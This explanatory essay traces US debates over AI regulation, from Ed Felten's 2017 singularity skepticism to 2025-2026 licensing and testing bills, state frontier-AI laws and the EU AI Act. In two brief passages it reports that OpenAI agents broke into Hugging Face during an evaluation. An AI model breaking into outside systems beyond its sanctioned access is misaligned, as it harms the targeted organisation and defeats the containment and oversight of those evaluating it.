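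How fast capabilities grow is therefore crucial. In January 2018, weeks after the hearing, Felten began a blog series on the "singularity", the idea that machine intelligence will at some point explode in capability. The first post, Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

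Felten answered with an example from chess, which Boing Boing's *Critical perspectives on the Singularity from eminent computer scientist Ed Felten* (2018) reproduced. For more than 30 years, computing power and chess algorithms improved exponentially, while the playing strength of chess programs, measured by their ratings, rose in nearly a straight line. In the second post, on the Princeton CITP blog, he supposed that designing machines gives similarly diminishing returns, so that a machine's intelligence, *I*, improves at a rate proportional to log *I*. After a long time *T*, intelligence then grows roughly as *T* log *T*, barely faster than a straight line. On a scale where the first machine scores 10, a machine 1,000 times as intelligent would improve only four times as fast, compared with 1,000 times as fast if the rate were proportional to *I* itself.

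Felten found diminishing returns "very plausible" but said that nobody could know for sure. In the philosophy paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) also concluded that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth. The AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano countered, in a reply to Felten's first post, that human output has grown faster than exponentially over the long run. He noted that annual population growth rose from 0.001% to 1%.

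Even if Felten is right about explosions, slow growth may not give regulators much warning. Chess programs improved steadily and still became far better than every human player. His Princeton CITP post *Singularity Skepticism 4* gives a simple model of why steady progress can have sudden effects. In the model, people make errors at a fixed rate, while the machine's error rate falls exponentially. The machine adds nothing while people do the task better, but once it overtakes them, most of the possible benefit arrives quickly.

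Figures from the 2016 report show how quickly AI can improve. In one image-recognition contest, the best program's error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, passing the human rate of about 5%. The rate halved roughly every 17 months. At that pace, half of all possible improvement over human performance would happen within 17 months of the program overtaking people. If an agency started adapting a rule at that point and took four years, more than four-fifths of the improvement would have happened by the time it finished.

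Felten meant the model as an argument against an intelligence explosion, since the gains level off. He applied it to one task at a time, which suited narrow AI, where machines overtake people at different tasks in different years. A general-purpose system could overtake people at many tasks within a short period, and many agencies would then have to adapt their rules at once.

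## How the case compares with proposals for an AI agency or licences

If many agencies had to adapt their rules at once, someone would have to coordinate them. Senator Brian Schatz proposed a body for this at Felten's 2017 hearing. Later proposals went further, with some creating a regulator for digital companies and others requiring developers to get a licence or approval before releasing a model. Congress could adopt any of these without the others, and several recent bills would give an existing department new powers over AI developers without creating a separate agency.

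### A commission to coordinate agencies

Schatz told the hearing that he intended to introduce a bill for an independent federal commission on AI. The commission would have been a resource and coordinating body for the more than 16 federal agencies that, by his count, governed the use of AI. He expected "bureaucratic turf wars" and inconsistent rules without it. It would also have taken up ethical questions on which the law was unclear. For example, employers may not ask job applicants about their religion or marital status, but they use software that could infer this from social media. Schatz did not mention giving the commission power to write binding rules or grant licences.

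The commission resembles the "new structures" that Felten called for a few minutes later, though he did not mention it. In writing, he preferred to leave coordination to his old White House subcommittee, which would depend more on a president's interest in the subject than an independent commission would. Senator Maggie Hassan complained in her written questions that the president had gone more than ten months without nominating a director for the White House science office.

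A June draft from the House Science Committee (2026) has a similar aim. Under the draft, a federal AI centre would help agencies exchange information with outside organisations. The secretary of commerce could study whether to make the centre an agency of the Commerce Department.

### A regulator for digital companies

In 2022 Senator Michael Bennet of Colorado introduced a bill for a Federal Digital Platform Commission, a five-member body that could make rules for companies such as social networks and search engines. A 2023 version extended the definition of a platform to companies whose content comes mainly from algorithms, which would have covered chatbots. The commission would have regulated companies by type, regardless of whether their customers were patients, voters or children.

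Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, made a broader argument for such a body in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency*. He accepted that existing agencies would remain responsible for the effects of AI in their own sectors, but he did not think that their separate decisions would add up to a national policy. His agency would work in three steps:

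1. It identifies a risk and estimates its size.
2. It brings industry experts together with its own to draft a code of conduct, then decides whether the code is good enough.
3. It checks whether companies follow the code and penalises those that don't.

Wheeler and Felten both thought it pointless to try to stop AI, and both wanted rules that vary with the risk. But Felten would have settled for informal guidelines, while Wheeler wanted a public body that could reject a weak code of conduct and punish companies for breaking an accepted one.

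In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), Wheeler called licensing impractical and anti-competitive, but argued for a dedicated regulator to develop and enforce standards.

### Licences and approval before release

The best-known call for licences came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which would itself have needed one. On 16 May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and be able to take the licence away. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, echoed him a few days later, according to Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside Altman, was closer to Felten's position because she wanted rules for particular uses of AI.

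In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for legislation under which an independent oversight body would issue licences for advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition.

Senators and witnesses at the May hearing cited the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as models, according to Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, which called the plan "a terrible idea". The burden of proof for a new drug is on the company, which can't sell it without first running trials and convincing the FDA that it is safe and effective for a stated use.

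The FDA is a sectoral regulator, and it already reviews medical devices that contain AI. Felten's approach therefore leaves room for approval before release, as California's permits for driverless cars also show. An FDA for AI would be a bigger departure because it would approve a model before anyone had settled what the model was for. A drug trial can test whether a pill lowers blood pressure in adults. There is no comparable test for a model that will serve both banks and pharmacists. *AI Regulation*, a Stanford study of several regulatory tools, finds that defining licensing standards that don't depend on the application is challenging.

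A licensing body could avoid much of this difficulty by testing only for a few dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. The licence would then mean much less than FDA approval. A model could pass and still give bad medical advice, so the medical regulator would still be needed.

### Federal proposals in 2025 and 2026

Hawley and Blumenthal's later Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, is more cautious than their framework. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data or the model itself on request. Anyone who released such a system without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

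The bill would make participation a condition of release, but a developer could still release a system that got a bad report, so this is not quite a licence. The department would have 360 days to recommend permanent arrangements to Congress, including any licensing requirements and, if necessary, a new agency. In effect, the bill would use testing to settle whether licences or an agency are needed, a question the two senators had already answered in 2023.

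Senator Mark Warner of Virginia proposed compulsory government testing in July 2026, Curi reported in *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). Under his bill, developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. The bill would also base a risk board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026).

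The most detailed recent design is the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would license outside inspectors but not developers. The duties increase with the developer's size:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents.
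- A developer with revenue above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years would also publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo a yearly audit.
- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion would also have to hire a licensed inspector for continuing assessment.

The inspector would judge whether the developer had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This resembles the weighing of risks in the 2016 report that Felten helped produce, but it covers a whole model instead of a car or a drone. An inspector who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary of commerce. The secretary could then restrict the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one.

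The FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on the secretary, who has to justify restricting a model, so any delay leaves the model in use. Licensing instead requires the developer to show that a model is safe enough, and the model stays off the market during any delay.

In September 2026, Senate leaders John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would give the government a stronger power, to block the release of models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. Stan (2026) relayed the terms from Reuters in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The bill would also require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The main dispute was over who should test the models, and Klobuchar insisted on a role for government experts.

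By the end of the month the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). That same week Warner asked the Senate to pass another measure, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent. Cruz's objection was enough to stop it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). House Speaker Mike Johnson had warned against smothering innovation, and President Trump had dismissed fears of an AI takeover (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

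The executive branch has so far relied on cooperation. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) describes an order from that June. By August, Sen. Warner and four Democratic colleagues were complaining of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards in a letter, which his office announced in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). A voluntary review can still leave companies unsure what the government will do.

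| Proposal | What it regulates | When | Who is in charge | Whose expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felten, 2017 | Products and activities in regulated sectors | As the sector's rules require | Existing regulators | Sector staff with technical advisers |
| Schatz, 2017 | Nothing directly; it coordinates agencies | Continuously | Existing regulators, helped by a commission | Not specified |
| Wheeler, 2023 | Companies offering digital and AI services | Mainly while the service is in use | New digital agency | Agency specialists and industry experts |
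| Altman, 2023 | Development above a set level of capability | Before the work goes ahead | New licensing agency | Not specified |
| Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | Models above 10^26 operations | Before release | Department of Energy | Government testers and outside assessors |
| Warner, 2026 | Frontier models | At least 21 days before release | NSA and a board based at NIST | Security and standards staff |
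| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | From training onwards | Department of Commerce | Licensed outside inspectors |

Apart from Schatz's commission, all these proposals came years after Felten's testimony. He is not known to have commented on them, and his 2017 remarks about narrow AI are not enough to establish what he would think of them.

### The arguments over an agency

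Opponents of an AI agency have long argued that nobody can define what it would regulate. At the 2017 hearing, Daniel Castro said that AI-specific rules were probably misguided in most cases. He advised lawmakers to ask whether the same problem arises when people do the work. This is good advice about biased hiring, but it is less useful for a danger that comes from the model itself.

The recent bills avoid the problem of definition by counting computing operations, but the count is only a rough guide to danger. As training becomes more efficient, a developer can build an equally capable model below the threshold. According to its summary, the FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary raise the threshold, but the summary mentions no power to lower it. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, any new definition would need another act of Congress. Both bills would probably cover fewer of the dangerous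 models over time.

Opponents also say that government already has the people it needs. R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* rejects the idea that America lacks the capacity to deal with AI. Opponents are often right about uses of AI, because a medical regulator knows far more about prescriptions than an AI agency would. But a banking regulator has no reason to employ people who can test whether a model would help make a biological weapon.

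The shortage of staff is another reason to do some of the work in one place. Felten told Senator Gary Peters that demand for highly skilled AI experts exceeded supply. If ten regulators rely on the same model, one team can test it and share the results, whereas ten teams would be hard to recruit. But creating an office does not by itself provide the team. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill establishes its under secretary in a single line of definitions and then assigns the office a long list of duties.

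Overlapping powers are a more practical problem. AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter*, which considers FDA-style approval for AI, raises the question of how a new agency would work with existing ones, since AI is used across the economy. If an AI agency suspended the model inside a diagnostic tool that the FDA had approved, a hospital using the tool would need to know whose decision applied and what to do with its patients in the meantime. The FRONTIER Act would make the commerce secretary's orders the only federal means of restricting a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This would settle who decides in such cases, but the hospital would still lose the tool if the secretary suspended the model.

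Another objection is that large companies would use licences to keep out competitors. An application that takes a year and costs $10 million would be a nuisance to OpenAI but could be fatal to a start-up. It is reasonable to be suspicious when the leading company asks for licensing. Size thresholds answer much of this objection, because a start-up exempt from the rules gains an advantage over the firms that must follow them, but they don't stop large firms from influencing the standards. Under the FRONTIER Act, the biggest developers would also hire their own inspectors, who might be lenient to avoid losing a client. The bill appears to address this danger by having federal auditors report every year on whether the inspectors are independent of the industry. Companies can capture a sectoral regulator too, so the objection counts more against licences and paid inspectors than against an AI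 agency as such.

An essay in Law & Liberty argues against making developers prove that a project is safe before they start, on the grounds that nobody can know what a model will do before it exists and that even ChatGPT's creators were surprised by what it could do. This is a strong objection to licences for training, but a weaker one to the bills of Hawley, Blumenthal and Warner, which would have government test a model before release. However, a check just before release would have come too late to stop the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they did so during an evaluation. Regulators who want both good evidence and early control need some power during development, such as the power to set strict rules for containing a model while its developer tests it.

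Wheeler, on the other side, objects mainly that the existing laws are old. The Federal Trade Commission's principal statute dates from 1914. He agreed with Lina Khan, then the commission's chair, that existing laws had no AI exception, but he thought they suited an industrial economy. Age alone is a poor argument against them, because a broad ban on deceiving customers applies to a chatbot as well as to a patent medicine. But such a ban much less clearly gives an agency the power to require tests before release, and the Supreme Court has become less willing to let agencies read major new powers into old statutes. No federal agency can currently license AI models, and Congress would almost certainly have to grant that power explicitly.

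Congress could give new authority over developers to an existing department, as most of the recent bills would do with the powers they create. The case for that authority is therefore considerably stronger than the case for a new agency. Wheeler is right that separate decisions by sector regulators do not make a national policy, but a coordinating commission like Schatz's might help produce one. The commission could do little about a developer that no sector regulator oversees, unless Congress gave someone authority over that developer.

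### What governments have enacted

Three American states have already placed duties directly on frontier developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, and calls this the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

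These laws depart from sectoral regulation because the duties apply whatever the model is used for. None of them requires a licence to release a model. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the state's emergency services office receives the incident reports. In New York the attorney general enforces the law, while a new office of AI specialists in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, oversees the developers. This arrangement is somewhere between Felten's approach and an AI agency. Illinois goes further and will require independent audits every year from 2028.

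The laws break with Felten's view that AI needed no special rules, but their method partly resembles his, since he wanted developers to state their systems' properties and provide evidence for them. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks and follow them. Both approaches have a similar weakness because the developer writes most of the promises. The FRONTIER Act would set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

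It would also stop states from imposing their own duties in these areas, while leaving them free to regulate how people and companies use AI. An earlier version, covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would have overridden state laws for only three years. There is a good case for a single standard, because a company may have to prepare two reports on the same event. California generally allows 15 days to report a serious incident, and New York allows 72 hours. But if Congress overrides the state laws and the federal office is weak, the public could have less protection than it has now.

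The European Union's AI Act combines both approaches. National authorities will check compliance for many high-risk uses, and financial supervisors will generally do this for banks. This part is close to sectoral regulation, although the rules are specific to AI. The EU has postponed most of it until December 2027 or later. The European Commission oversees general-purpose models through its AI Office. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum fine is about 15 times New York's $1 million limit for a first violation.

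Even so, a developer does not need the Commission's permission to release a general-purpose model in Europe. It has to document the model and, if the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, notify the Commission and manage that risk. The Commission can step in after release. The Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it is uncertain how far the Commission could act on a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.
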